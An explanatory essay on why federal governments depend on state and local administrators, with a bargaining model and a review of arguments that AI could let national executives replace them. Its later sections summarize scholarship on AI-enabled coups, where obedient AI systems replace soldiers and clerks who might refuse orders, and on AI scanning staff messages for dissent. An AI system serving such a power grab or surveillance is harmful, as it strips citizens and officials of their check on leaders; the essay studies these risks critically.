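# National dependence on state and local administrators, and whether AI could end it

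## Who carries out national laws in federal countries

A federation is a country whose constitution divides power between a national government and the governments of its parts, which are called states, provinces, cantons or, in Germany, Länder. Typically neither level can change that division alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The United States, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, India and Brazil are all federations. Their national parliaments pass laws on taxes, pensions, crime and voting, but the people who apply those laws to individual cases very often work for a state, a county or a city. They work out what a family owes, decide whether an applicant qualifies, make arrests and open polling places. AI systems now do a growing share of clerical work, so a national government might be able to do centrally what it has so far needed local officials to do.

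*Subnational administrators* are state, provincial, county or city officials who carry out laws or programmes that a national government cares about. Examples include a tax inspector employed by Bavaria and a county clerk in Arkansas who registers voters for a presidential election. The *national executive* is the president or prime minister and the departments under them. A *cooperative programme* is set up by national law, funded in whole or in part by national money, and run by states or localities. *Administrative dependence* means that a national government cannot carry out a policy well without subnational administrators.

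In *Uncooperative Federalism*, the American legal scholars Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009) treat this dependence as one of the main sources of state power. They quote Larry Kramer, another legal scholar, who remarked in 1994 that Congress cannot realistically "fire" the states and have federal bureaucrats take over the programmes that states run. This is partly a claim about staffing, so headcounts can roughly check it.

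### Four functions, four federations

Federations do not all hand the same jobs to local officials. The table sets out who does most of the work in four areas.

| Function | United States | Germany | Switzerland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income tax | Federal agency | Länder tax offices | Cantons | Federal agency, which also collects for most provinces |
| Benefits | States: food aid, Medicaid, unemployment insurance. Federal: Social Security | Federal agency: unemployment insurance. Municipalities: housing benefit, social assistance | Cantons and communes: social assistance. Cantonal and employers' funds: most old-age pensions | Federal: old-age pensions, unemployment insurance. Provinces: social assistance |
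| Policing | Mostly city police and county sheriffs | Länder police; federal police at borders, railways and airports | Cantonal police | Provincial and city forces; in most provinces, also federal police under contract |
| National elections | Mostly counties and towns | Municipalities, under Land and federal returning officers | Cantons and communes | National agency |

The US Internal Revenue Service collects the federal income tax with its own staff, and the states collect their own taxes separately. People who write about federal dependence on the states sometimes list revenue among the things Washington needs them for, but this is wrong for the income tax. Better federal software would not take work away from state tax officials, because they do not collect the federal income tax.

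In Germany, the tax offices of the states (Länder) assess and collect income tax, corporation tax and most value added tax, and the federation takes its share of the proceeds. The federal customs service collects customs and excise duties. In *Verwaltungsföderalismus* ("administrative federalism"), Maier (2023) lists taxes that belong partly or wholly to the federation among the tasks that the Länder perform on its behalf. Swiss cantons likewise assess and collect the direct federal tax, and keep about a fifth of it.

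Germany's Länder administer much more than taxes. The federation makes most laws and the Länder do most of the administration. According to the Forum of Federations, they carry out a large part of federal legislation as well as their own. The European Committee of the Regions' *Germany Introduction* explains that, under the constitution, they carry out federal laws either under federal oversight or on federal commission. Municipalities are legally part of the Länder, not a third level of government, and the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Federalism and Local Government* explains that they carry out many state tasks as the Länder's local offices. A town clerk can therefore end up administering a federal law on housing benefit.

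The US federal government has its own agencies for many of its laws, and it usually offers states money when it wants them to do the work. In the large cooperative programmes that result, states decide who gets food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and who gets health cover under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In some states, including California and New York, county offices handle SNAP applications. States also run unemployment insurance, where their own payroll taxes fund ordinary benefits and federal money pays for administration. The federal government runs all of Social Security, which pays pensions to retired workers, except that a state agency normally makes the first medical decision on disability claims, at federal expense.

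### How many people each level employs in the United States

The Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Size & Composition* (2026) puts federal civilian employment at 2,017,021 in September 2026, though some data from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's newer title) are incomplete. Counts from these records omit many people who work for the government. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, which uses the same underlying database, leaves out the Postal Service, the intelligence agencies, uniformed troops and contractors.

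US state and local governments employed 20.3 million people in March 2025, 14.7 million of them at the local level, according to the Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll Summary Report* (Isaac, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026). That is ten for every federal employee.

The ratio is somewhat misleading, because 11.4 million of the 20.3 million work in education, mostly in schools, and teachers don't carry out federal law in the sense that matters here. Without them, 8.9 million remain. A third of federal civilians work for the Department of War, which leaves about 1.35 million for everything else. The ratio then falls to between six and seven to one, and even this overstates the dependence, since the 8.9 million include firefighters, bus drivers and park staff. Still, to take over just a tenth of the work those 8.9 million do, Washington would have to enlarge its civilian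 workforce outside defence by about two thirds.

The federal workforce has instead been shrinking. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the workforce at 22 major agencies fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. The Department of Education lost over 45 percent of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost about 1 percent. On staffing alone, Kramer's remark still holds, at least for programmes as large as Medicaid.

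State and local governments also employ most police officers in the United States. Federal agencies had 133,798 full-time officers with power to arrest or carry firearms in fiscal year 2023, according to *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026), which omits the armed forces and a few confidential units. The comparable but older *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022) found 788,000 full-time sworn state and local officers, nearly six for each federal officer.

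Only 9 percent of federal officers mainly patrol or answer calls. That is about 12,000 people for the whole country, roughly the number of sworn officers in Alabama. Seventy percent mainly investigate or enforce criminal law, a category that covers most of the border and immigration agencies, and 12 percent guard prisoners.

State and local officers spend most of their time on state law, so these figures do not measure how much federal work they do. But federal agencies rely heavily on them for drug and gun crime, and form joint task forces with them in which local officers receive federal powers. The Brennan Center's *Federalism as a Check on Abuses by Federal Law Enforcement* (2025) argues that federal agencies depend on their local partners far more than those partners depend on them, because the local forces have more officers and know the area. The Brennan Center is a legal institute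 that has openly criticized recent federal raids. The headcounts are consistent with its claim, but nobody can put a precise figure on it, because the Congressional Research Service found in 2014 that there was no official roster of federal task forces.

Local officers are also spread across many agencies. Gardner and Scott counted 17,541 state and local agencies, 69 percent of which had 24 or fewer sworn officers. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that 17,075 agencies, or 87.3 percent of those enrolled, submitted crime data for 2025. That implies an enrolment of about 19,600, though the FBI may define agencies differently from the census. On either count, a president who wants help from local police has to deal with a great many separate chiefs and sheriffs. But 80 large agencies employed 29 percent of all sworn officers in 2018, so a few dozen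 agreements would reach a good share of them.

Federal law sets minimum standards for elections, and several federal agencies help with security, military voters and testing, but none of them runs a polling place. Counties have primary responsibility for running elections in 36 states, according to the National Association of Counties' *2026 Intergovernmental Roundtable* (2026). Cities and towns do the job in some New England and Midwestern states, and in a few states, such as Alaska, the state does most of the work.

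Sources differ on how many local election authorities the United States has. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) reports that the federal survey of the 2024 election covered 6,461 jurisdictions. *Helping America Vote* (2025), a handbook the commission wrote with the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives more than 8,000, and Ballotpedia's *Who runs elections in the United States?* (2024) cites an estimate above 10,000. The counts probably differ partly because several offices often share the work. In Alabama, a sheriff, a probate judge, a court clerk and a board of registrars all help run elections. The smallest jurisdictions have fewer than 100 registered voters, while Los Angeles County has more than 5.8 million.

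### Desk work and work on the spot

A caseworker at a screen and a deputy at a front door differ greatly in how much of their work AI could replace, but a headcount counts them the same. *Desk work* here means deciding, matching and paying, where the official starts from records and produces another record, such as an approval, a bill or a payment. *On-the-spot work* needs a person in a particular place. All four functions include both, in very different proportions.

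Collecting tax is mostly desk work. Employers and banks report what they paid to whom, and the tax office checks those reports against tax returns and sends a refund or a demand for payment. Someone still has to visit restaurants that take cash, inspect warehouse stock, and seize property from debtors who will not pay.

Some of the work of administering benefits can be done remotely, and some needs a visit. To process a SNAP application, a caseworker checks the applicant's identity, compares the stated income with wage records, interviews the applicant (usually by telephone), calculates a monthly amount and has it loaded on a card. The caseworker can do all of this without meeting the applicant in person. But the amount depends on who lives and eats together, and no database records that reliably. Other parts of the welfare system do need a visit, such as inspecting a nursing home that Medicaid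 pays for, examining a disabled claimant, or helping an applicant who cannot manage the forms.

Policing depends more on work that people must do in person, such as patrol, arrest, transport and custody. Searching databases, going through recordings, drafting a warrant application and choosing whom to look for are all desk tasks, and they can take up most of the hours in an investigation. The 2018 census recorded 427,000 full-time civilian employees in addition to sworn officers, but that category includes officers with limited or no powers of arrest, so not all of them are desk workers.

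Elections divide most cleanly into desk work and in-person work. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) reported that between the close of registration for the 2022 election and the close for 2024, officials received 103.5 million registration transactions, sent 38.8 million notices to confirm voters' details, and removed 21.3 million names from the rolls. Only 6.4 percent of the transactions were classed as in-person registration, while motor vehicle offices and automatic registration supplied more than half. The in-person work involved 95,815 voting locations and 772,433 poll workers. (The counties' association credits its members with more than 100,000 polling places in 36 states alone, which is hard to reconcile with the federal total.) Over 72 percent of voters cast their ballots in person in 2024, and nearly half of the jurisdictions had serious difficulty finding and keeping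 poll workers. Voting by mail moves some of this labour to the desk, but people still have to empty the drop boxes, through which voters returned about 42 percent of mail ballots.

The line between the two kinds of work is less firm than it looks, because desk work often depends on local knowledge. *Helping America Vote* describes an apartment complex in Maricopa County, Arizona, that straddles two school districts, so residents in one half need a different ballot from their neighbours in the other. A computer can instantly match an address to a ballot once somebody has the boundary right, but staff sometimes make errors when they turn maps into address lists, and the local office fixes them. Even when a machine can do a task, the national government may not have the legal authority to make the decision.

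Much of the work that American states do for the federal government in administering benefits is desk work, as is nearly all of the work that the German Länder do for theirs in administering taxes. Policing and running polling places still require hundreds of thousands of people to be there in person. How much can subnational administrators obtain or prevent because a national government needs their work? And could AI systems run by the national government do enough of that work, well enough, to end this power?

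## How dependence on local officials gives them leverage

*Leverage* is what state and local administrators can obtain or prevent because a national government needs their work. A state agency with leverage might win looser rules, more money or a delay, or keep a policy from taking effect in its territory. Its leverage depends on the national government's *replacement option*, which is what that government could achieve, and at what cost, if the state refused to help.

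The framers of the US constitution had experienced this problem under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, when Congress relied on the states to carry out its laws and they often failed to. Young notes in *States in the Separation of Powers* that ending this dependence was a central aim of the new constitution. The dependence returned in the twentieth century, with the states' consent, as Congress created one cooperative programme after another.

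### The power of the servant

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argued in 2009 that states have power even as Washington's agents, which they called the power of the servant. They traced it to three sources: dependence, integration, and the fact that state officials serve two masters. American scholars of federalism had long thought that states drew their power from independence and could resist Washington in the fields where they made their own policy. Those who studied cooperative programmes saw the states as Washington's agents and treated disobedience as a failure of supervision.

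Dependence gives state officials discretion, because the people who do the work decide much of how to do it and what to do first. It also lets them bargain, and their position improves with time. Before a programme starts, federal officials can threaten to run it without the states, though state officials may doubt that they would. Ten years later the threat is even less credible, because the states have the trained staff and the expertise.

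Integration means the regular contact between state and federal officials who run a programme together, through which they learn whom to call and which rules are flexible. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken borrow a comparison from the legal scholar Richard Schragger, who found that French mayors had more influence than American ones. The French mayors had less legal independence, but they dealt with the ministries constantly, while American mayors came to Washington as outsiders asking for money. The comparison is imperfect because French mayors could also hold national office.

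State officials who run a federal programme answer both to the federal government, which sets the programme's rules, and to their state's voters, who may dislike those rules. The officials therefore have a reason to resist and some protection if they do. Young points out that federal agencies have very little say over which state employees work on a federal programme. The agencies can cut off the money or suspend the state's role, but the employees still answer to the state.

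*Our Federalism(s)* (Gerken 2012) likens local officials' power to that of a street-level bureaucrat, an official who applies general rules to individual people. This power lasts only as long as the national government lets local officials keep their discretion. Congress can rewrite the rules, and a federal agency can do the work itself if it has a good enough replacement for them.

### What the states obtained

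Vehicle testing under the Clean Air Act is the clearest of Bulman-Pozen and Gerken's cases. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common pollutants, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. If a plan falls short, the agency may take over. When states had to set up programmes to test car exhausts, several refused to submit plans and others ran programmes that did little. The agency at first insisted on centres that only tested cars. California wanted garages to both test and repair them, and the agency gave way, then let any state use the same approach. It never took over the testing, because it lacked the capacity.

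California's power to set its own vehicle emission standards rests on federal permission, although people often treat it as another example of leverage from dependence on local officials. Congress told the EPA to grant the state waivers from the national rules because California had regulated car exhausts first. Other states may adopt California's standards, and the EPA generally followed them after a few years. This gives California a great deal of influence, but Washington can withdraw the permission without hiring any inspectors. The EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gases in 2008 and withdrew one in 2019, and in June 2025 the president signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled three more.

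Federal permission also explains much of the states' influence on welfare policy. Aid to Families with Dependent Children paid cash to poor families, and from 1962 states could apply for waivers from its rules. By 1996, 46 states had one. Wisconsin told recipients in one project to look for work and stopped their payments after two years. Michigan required twenty hours a week of work, training or volunteering. Congress put most of these states' goals into national law in 1996. But some federal officials had encouraged the waivers because they wanted to change the programme themselves, and conservative writers had argued for work requirements throughout the 1980s. Wisconsin and Michigan gave their allies in Washington a working example, but it is harder to argue that they forced the federal government to change the programme.

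The Patriot Act of 2001 expanded federal powers of surveillance and investigation. Eight states passed resolutions against it, and five said they would not help enforce the parts they thought unconstitutional. Alaska told its agencies not to assist an investigation without reasonable suspicion of a crime. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken concede that nobody can tell whether this hindered federal agents, because so much of the enforcement was secret. Congress renewed the Act and made many of the disputed provisions permanent.

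Marijuana is better evidence, though they place it at the edge of their theory. Federal law banned the drug, but state and local officers made about 99 percent of the arrests. By 2009, thirteen states had dropped their own penalties for medical use, and federal agents could do little more than carry out some well-publicized raids and prosecutions in California. Litman (2025), in *The Rise of Post-Supremacy Federalism*, describes thousands of state-licensed cannabis shops that now openly violate federal law. A shortage of federal officers only partly explains this, because Congress also rejected proposals to pay for more enforcement in those states.

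A refusal often delays a national policy but achieves little else. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for the driving licences that people show to board a plane. By 2009, eleven states had passed laws forbidding their officials to carry it out, and nine more had denounced it. The federal government repeatedly postponed the deadline. Airport checks began in May 2025, seventeen years after the original date. By then, every state was issuing licences that met the standard. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay, but it began twelve years after the original deadline.

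Desk work can give a state leverage too. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration stepped up its reviews of people receiving disability benefits, and many lost their benefits. State agencies conducted the reviews, and a number of them refused to continue, some on their governors' orders. In 1984 Congress made it harder to end a person's benefits. Federal judges had also been ruling against the reviews, so the states were not solely responsible for the change.

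### Officials whom a president cannot dismiss

*Federalism for the Worst Case* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman, 2020) is about a different danger, a president who sets out to dismantle democracy. Elected leaders who have done this elsewhere usually began by taking control of judges, prosecutors, police and election officials. After a failed coup against Hugo Chávez in 2002, the Venezuelan government went on to disband the Caracas metropolitan police, then the country's largest force, which answered to an opposition mayor. It created a national police force that later helped put down protests. In Russia, Vladimir Putin gained the power to appoint regional governors and to dismiss them on grounds as vague as "loss of trust".

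The US constitution gives the president no power to appoint or dismiss state officials, even in an emergency. Under the *anti-commandeering rule*, the federal government may not order states or their officers to carry out federal law. Most police officers work for states and localities, and state prosecutors' offices had about 78,000 staff in 2007, compared with 11,392 in federal prosecutors' offices. State prosecutors can also charge a president's allies with state crimes, which a presidential pardon does not cover.

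Landau and colleagues claim only that these officials would slow a president down. A determined president with enough time and the support of Congress would probably succeed. But having to go state by state might give the opposition time to regroup or win an election. In Hungary, by contrast, the governing party rewrote the electoral laws soon after a single victory.

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that the federal bureaucracy is too big for an authoritarian to control. Landau and colleagues answer that a president can reassign federal employees, reorganize their agencies and weaken the rules that protect their jobs. If a federal agency took over the work of county officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, that work would pass to employees the president can at least pressure.

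How much protection this offers depends on who holds local office. Officials of the president's party may be glad to help, and the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq object that states can pass anti-democratic laws themselves. Landau and colleagues reply that the opposition will almost always control a good number of states, and that party rivalry gives those states more reason to resist. Their reply is convincing for a takeover of the whole country, but less so for a close election, which a few friendly officials in the right places might tip. The same independence shielded the southern states under Jim Crow, when they used their control of elections to keep Black citizens from voting. Landau and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the arrangement is good on balance.

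### A bargaining model

A small model shows how the option of replacing local officials affects their leverage. Suppose a national government (the centre) wants a region to carry out a policy. The numbers in the model are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real programme.

Full delivery of the policy is worth 100 to the centre, after any grants it pays. With local help, administration costs the centre 10, so cooperation yields 90. Without local help, the centre can deliver only a share *q* of the policy, at a cost *R*, which gives it 100*q* − *R*. The region gains *g* from cooperating, mostly federal money, and nothing if it refuses. To secure an agreement, the centre may grant a concession, such as extra money or a looser rule, worth *t* in the same units.

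If the two sides agree, the centre ends up with 90 − *t* and the region with *g* + *t*. Compared with no agreement, they are better off together by 90 − (100*q* − *R*) + *g*. Assume that they split this surplus equally, as in the standard solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The region's half must equal *g* + *t*, so:

*t* = (90 − (100*q* − *R*) − *g*) / 2

| Replacement option | *q* | *R* | *g* | Centre's payoff alone | Concession *t* |
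|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and expensive | 0.4 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Poor but cheap | 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Good but expensive | 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 55 | 5 |
| Good and cheaper | 0.8 | 15 | 25 | 65 | 0 |
| Good and cheaper, with more money at stake | 0.8 | 15 | 45 | 65 | −10 |

In the first row, the centre would get only 15 by itself, so it grants a concession of 25 and keeps 65. The region gets 50. Each side is 50 better off than without a deal.

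In the fourth row the concession has fallen to zero, although local officials still do all the work. The centre still prefers cooperation, which is worth 90 to it, to acting alone, which is worth only 65. But it could now manage tolerably well without local officials, and both sides know it. Counting lost jobs in county offices would not reveal this change. AI could have this effect if it improved what a national agency could do alone, even if the agency never used it.

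Improving the replacement's quality matters more here than cutting its cost, because quality has more room to improve. The replacement costs 25 at the start, so making it free would save the centre only 25, and the region would still win a concession of 12.5. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 1 would add 60 to the centre's payoff and eliminate the concession. Quality also matters more wherever the undelivered part of a policy is worth more than the replacement costs. This is probably true of a large benefit programme, where paying the right people is worth far more than the clerks cost. Cost would matter more if the replacement already delivered 90 percent of the policy but cost 60.

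A negative *t* means that the region makes the concession. In the last row, the region has so much federal money at stake that it gives up 10 to keep the arrangement, perhaps by paying more of the programme's costs or accepting a condition it dislikes. It stays in because it is still 35 better off than if it refused.

Two of Bulman-Pozen and Gerken's sources of power fit into the formula. Dependence is a low *q* or a high *R*. Serving two masters affects *g*, because a governor whose voters hate the policy gains less by cooperating. If cooperating lost the governor enough support to lower *g* from 25 to −15, the concession in the first row would rise from 25 to 45. Integration has no term of its own, since it works largely through friendships and early access, before bargaining begins. The model also has only one region. A federal agency that could stand in for one small state might not be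 able to replace twenty at once, so states that refuse together have more leverage than each would have alone.

### Federal money as counter-leverage

States also depend on Washington for money, but Huq and Clopton observe in *Agonistic Federalism* (2026) that theorists of the servant's power did not give federal funding a central place. In 2023 the federal government collected $4.67 trillion in taxes and sent $4.56 trillion back to states and their residents. Most of this went through social programmes, and much of it went directly to individuals, so a president could not withhold anything close to the full sum from state governments. But the part that passes through state budgets is large, and until recently federal agencies seldom withheld it.

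Huq and Clopton argue that since January 2025 the Trump administration has turned federal money against states whose policies it opposes. That February, the Department of Homeland Security had Citibank take $80.5 million out of New York City's accounts, allegedly to recover money the city had spent on resettling refugees. In April, the Department of Agriculture paused grants to Maine, including money that helped feed children, because the state let transgender girls compete in school sports. The administration also threatened all federal funding for Maine's public schools. During the government shutdown in October, it froze or cancelled about $27.2 billion meant for states that lean Democratic, compared with $739 million for states that lean Republican.

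The demands often had nothing to do with the programme whose money was at risk. In the model, this can work because threatening a state's school funding raises what the state stands to lose by refusing, even though it does nothing to improve the federal government's replacement option. An administration can therefore remove a state's leverage without being able to do any of the state's work. If the replacement stays as poor and expensive as in the first row of the table, raising *g* from 25 to 75 reduces the concession from 25 to zero.

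A president who cares little about a programme is also hard to bargain with, because he or she can abandon it. Larry Kramer remarked that Congress, by contrast, could neither abandon the programmes nor "fire" the states. If full delivery is worth only 20 to the centre, cooperation yields 10, and replacing the region would cost more than it achieved, so the centre's alternative is to do nothing. With *g* at 25, the concession comes to −7.5, which means that the region, though still indispensable to the programme, has to make a concession to the centre to keep it going.

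It is less certain how well the tactic has worked. Twenty-two states, the District of Columbia and the governor of Kentucky won an injunction against a general freeze on federal grants in early 2025. Maine obtained a court order restoring its child nutrition money, and the department later settled. States have less to fear from a threat that a judge will probably block, but they still have to plan their budgets while they wait for a ruling. Huq and Clopton document the threats, the sums and the early court decisions, but they do not count how many states changed a policy as a result. Their evidence that the administration used money this way is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it got what it wanted.

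Huq and Clopton also consider what the states could do in return. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, hinted in June 2025 that the state might cut off the money it sends to Washington. In 2022 the federal government took in $83 billion more from California than it sent back. But the state government handles almost none of the money Washington collects, because the Internal Revenue Service collects the income tax directly. Huq and Clopton think that courts would strike down a state law telling residents not to pay. California could hold back the federal tax it withholds from its own employees' wages, or sell the federal bonds it owns, but neither comes close to what Newsom suggested.

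### The Basque Country, where the region collects the taxes

The Basque Country, a region of about 2.2 million people in northern Spain, has the control over tax collection that Newsom lacks. Under the Economic Agreement, the treasuries of its three provinces collect income tax, corporation tax, value added tax and most other taxes. The region then pays Madrid a yearly sum, the *cupo* or quota, for what the national government still does on its behalf, such as defence and foreign affairs. Officials calculate the quota by taking 6.24 percent of the national budget for those functions and making a series of adjustments. The two governments negotiate the details in a committee on which each has the same number of seats.

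Madrid has much less financial leverage over the Basque government than Washington has over Maine. If talks break down, the region already has the revenue, and Madrid has to wait for a payment. This corresponds to a low *g* in the model. With the poor replacement option in the first row, setting *g* to zero raises the region's concession from 25 to 37.5. Politicians in other regions have complained for years that the quota is too low and leaves the Basque government with far more to spend per person than their own governments have.

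Basque leverage comes from the law as well as from collecting the taxes. Spain's national tax agency collects most of the taxes in nearly all the other regions and could probably learn to do so in Bilbao, but the 1978 constitution protects the historic rights of the Basque provinces. Collecting taxes did not protect them from a ruler who ignored the law. In 1937, during the civil war, Francisco Franco abolished the agreement in Biscay and Gipuzkoa, which had opposed him, and kept it in Álava, which had not. The two provinces got it back only in 1981.

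The Basques also gain leverage from their votes in the national parliament. In 2017 Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy led a minority government and needed the five deputies of the Basque Nationalist Party to pass his budget. In return for their votes, the Basques got a new quota and about €1.4 billion to settle disputes over earlier quotas. Catalonia helps to separate the effect of such votes from the effect of collecting taxes, because its nationalist parties have also traded their votes in Madrid, often for large concessions, while the national agency collects most of its taxes. When the Catalan president asked for a fiscal agreement like the Basque one in 2012, Rajoy refused. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of collecting taxes, because the constitution gives Catalonia no guarantee equivalent to the Basques'. But it does suggest that a region can more easily defend an arrangement in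 which it already holds the money than obtain one.

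## The argument that AI could free national executives from local officials

A national government that could manage without local officials would have little reason to make concessions to them. Since 2025, several legal scholars and AI researchers have argued that AI could let political leaders do without many of the people they now rely on. Most of these writers mean people who already work for the leader, such as civil servants and soldiers. The US president cannot dismiss state and local officials or give them orders, so extending the argument to them takes extra steps.

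### Presidents and their own employees

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the American legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025) argues that a president cannot personally supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees, whatever control the constitution gives the president over the executive branch. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders in the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Staff can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. Rozenshtein thinks that the AI tools of 2025 were already good enough to remove much of this practical limit. Of the five ways he describes in which AI could increase a president's power, the two most relevant to local officials are automated enforcement and AI that stands in for the president's judgment.

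Governments have never had enough staff to enforce every law, so prosecutors and agencies choose which violations to pursue, and American courts mostly leave that choice to them. Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders the Department of Homeland Security to build a single system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an enforcement order for each, without anyone deciding which cases are worth pursuing. The president could even claim a duty to do this, since Congress wrote the law and a lack of staff would no longer excuse ignoring it. Punishment would become harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set the penalties expecting officials to overlook minor cases.

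In this example, the software finds the people and writes the orders, but immigration officers still have to carry out millions of those orders. If a president had a complete list but too few officers, he or she might need local police more than before.

AI could also stand in for the president's judgment. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort the replies. It later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could search all staff messages for signs of dissent, and that Meta could not prevent this because the model is openly available. The next step would be to train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social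 media posts, and use it to check every memo against the president's likely wishes. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. The model could generate an opinion on all the others, down to wetland permits and organic food labels, and the president would occasionally check a few of its decisions.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that presidents would gain more from using AI to gather information from below than to pass their preferences down. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, expects a single system in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government and advises the president directly. Gathering information may also be the more important use for relations with the states, because a president usually knows what he or she wants from local officials but has poor information about what thousands of police forces and benefit offices do.

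Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars, explains why human staff sometimes resist orders. The law protects civil servants who refuse an illegal order, and those who obey one may face prosecution under a later president. They also have their own moral commitments, and they leak to the press. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software as a human clerk would. It has none of these reasons to resist unless somebody builds them in. The scholars call AI a centralizing technology because one institution can control data centres and trained models much more easily than the skills of millions of people.

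In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take the argument to its extreme. Even dictators need soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea, where several military commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced soldiers and clerks, that person could seize power with almost no supporters. Davidson and his colleagues worry especially about AI replacing staff at institutions that check a leader, such as electoral commissions. They also observe that governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would make it easier to use those powers against opponents. Their scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts, while Rozenshtein's argument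 requires far less capable AI.

Ordinary citizens could lose influence in a similar way. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced to, which gives the public some power over them. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought suggests that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

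### Extending the argument to states and cities

States barely appear in these works. The Lawfare agenda's only question about them is whether citizens need better protection against states that misuse AI. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* sets out a research agenda for what he calls "AI federalism", but its subject is how federal and state institutions make policy about AI.

Lee's *Data Sanctuaries* (2026) comes much closer. Lee asks why "sanctuary" states and cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement, have been less successful than the northern states that once protected people fleeing slavery. The northern states could withhold the help of their officers and courts, but Lee argues that the federal government now mainly wants data. Sharing a database seems harmless because the state still has it afterward, whereas lending officers leaves the state with fewer. The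 data become more useful when a federal agency combines them with records from elsewhere and searches them with AI.

Local officials may not know they are helping. The sheriff of Alameda County, California, announced a policy of "zero contact" with the immigration agency, but the county had received more than $1 million from a federal programme that helps pay for jailing certain undocumented prisoners. Lee warns that such programmes pass information to the federal government.

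Lee does not measure how many arrests depended on shared data, and accepts that reliance on federal money explains part of the states' weakness. The article makes a good case that the mechanism exists but gives little idea of its size. It is also mostly about information. The broader claim, that AI could end administrative dependence, is still an inference from what others have written about federal staff. It needs four premises:

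1. Subnational administrators have leverage because the national government needs their labour.
2. AI can supply that labour.
3. The national executive would control the AI.
4. The law would allow the national executive to use it for this purpose.

American states get much of their leverage from labour. Liberal Currents' *Fixing Federalism* cites the political scientist Martha Derthick, who argued that states have kept their power mainly because they, and especially local governments, have far more administrative capacity than Washington. But the Basque Country's leverage also comes from the Spanish constitution and from its deputies' votes in Madrid, and AI would not change either. AI could eliminate leverage completely only where labour was its sole source.

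Whether AI can supply the labour depends on the job. Rozenshtein's most impressive figures are about sorting large amounts of data. Project Maven, a military system that analyses video, lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. The body that supervises American stockbrokers screens 600 billion transactions a day. Neither task is much like working out whether a grandmother buys and cooks food with the rest of the household.

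The federal government has a head start in controlling the AI. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) describes federal systems as larger and more firmly established than those of states and cities, which tend to use AI for specific administrative problems. But private companies' systems now run part of the government's work, so a president might have to share control with them.

States can buy AI too, and a state that uses it to run a programme cheaply becomes a better partner but not much harder to replace. In the bargaining model, administration by the region costs the centre 10. Even if AI made it free, the region's concession would rise by only 5.

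Rozenshtein believes that current constitutional doctrine would permit what he describes inside federal agencies. But if Congress has given a task to the states, a president may need new legislation to take it back.

### Substitution, monitoring and threats

*Substitution* means having national staff or national AI systems do the work of subnational administrators. Suppose a family in Ohio applies for food aid on a federal website instead of through a county office. An AI agent does everything a county caseworker does now, including the telephone interview, and a federal employee reviews the doubtful cases. The county no longer decides anything, so the governor cannot slow the programme down by instructing county staff.

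Under *monitoring*, subnational administrators still do the work, but the national executive watches them closely enough to remove their discretion. Secure Communities, a federal programme that ran from 2008 to 2014 and again from 2017 to 2021, is a rough example. Local police sent the FBI the fingerprints of people they arrested, and the FBI passed them on to immigration databases, so immigration agents could learn who was in a county jail without any local officer deciding to tell them. The sheriff still controlled the jail and could make it easier or harder for agents to collect a prisoner.

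Matching fingerprints did not require modern AI, but AI could extend the method to decisions that leave a written record. Federal reviewers now recheck only a sample of SNAP cases. An AI system could read every file on the day a caseworker closed it and flag any caseworker who had waived a rule. This would achieve little by itself, because the president cannot dismiss the caseworker. Federal officials would still have to sue or cut the state's funding, so monitoring is most useful to a government already willing to apply financial pressure.

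A president might also get results just by threatening to replace state officials with AI. For example, a governor might announce that the state's offices will not apply a new work requirement for food aid. The Department of Agriculture could reply that it has run the last three months of the state's applications through its own AI system and could take over in January. If the governor gives in, every caseworker keeps their job, but the state has lost its leverage.

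AI could make national threats to run programs without the states believable again, even against states that have spent decades building up trained staff. Software that works in one state can be adapted to another's rules and records, so states would gain less by refusing together. AI would not have helped the Environmental Protection Agency with vehicle testing, because a person still has to attach a probe to the exhaust pipe. Researchers will find the effect of these threats hard to study, since outsiders cannot easily tell a state that gave in to a threat from one that cooperated willingly.

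### Objections and replies

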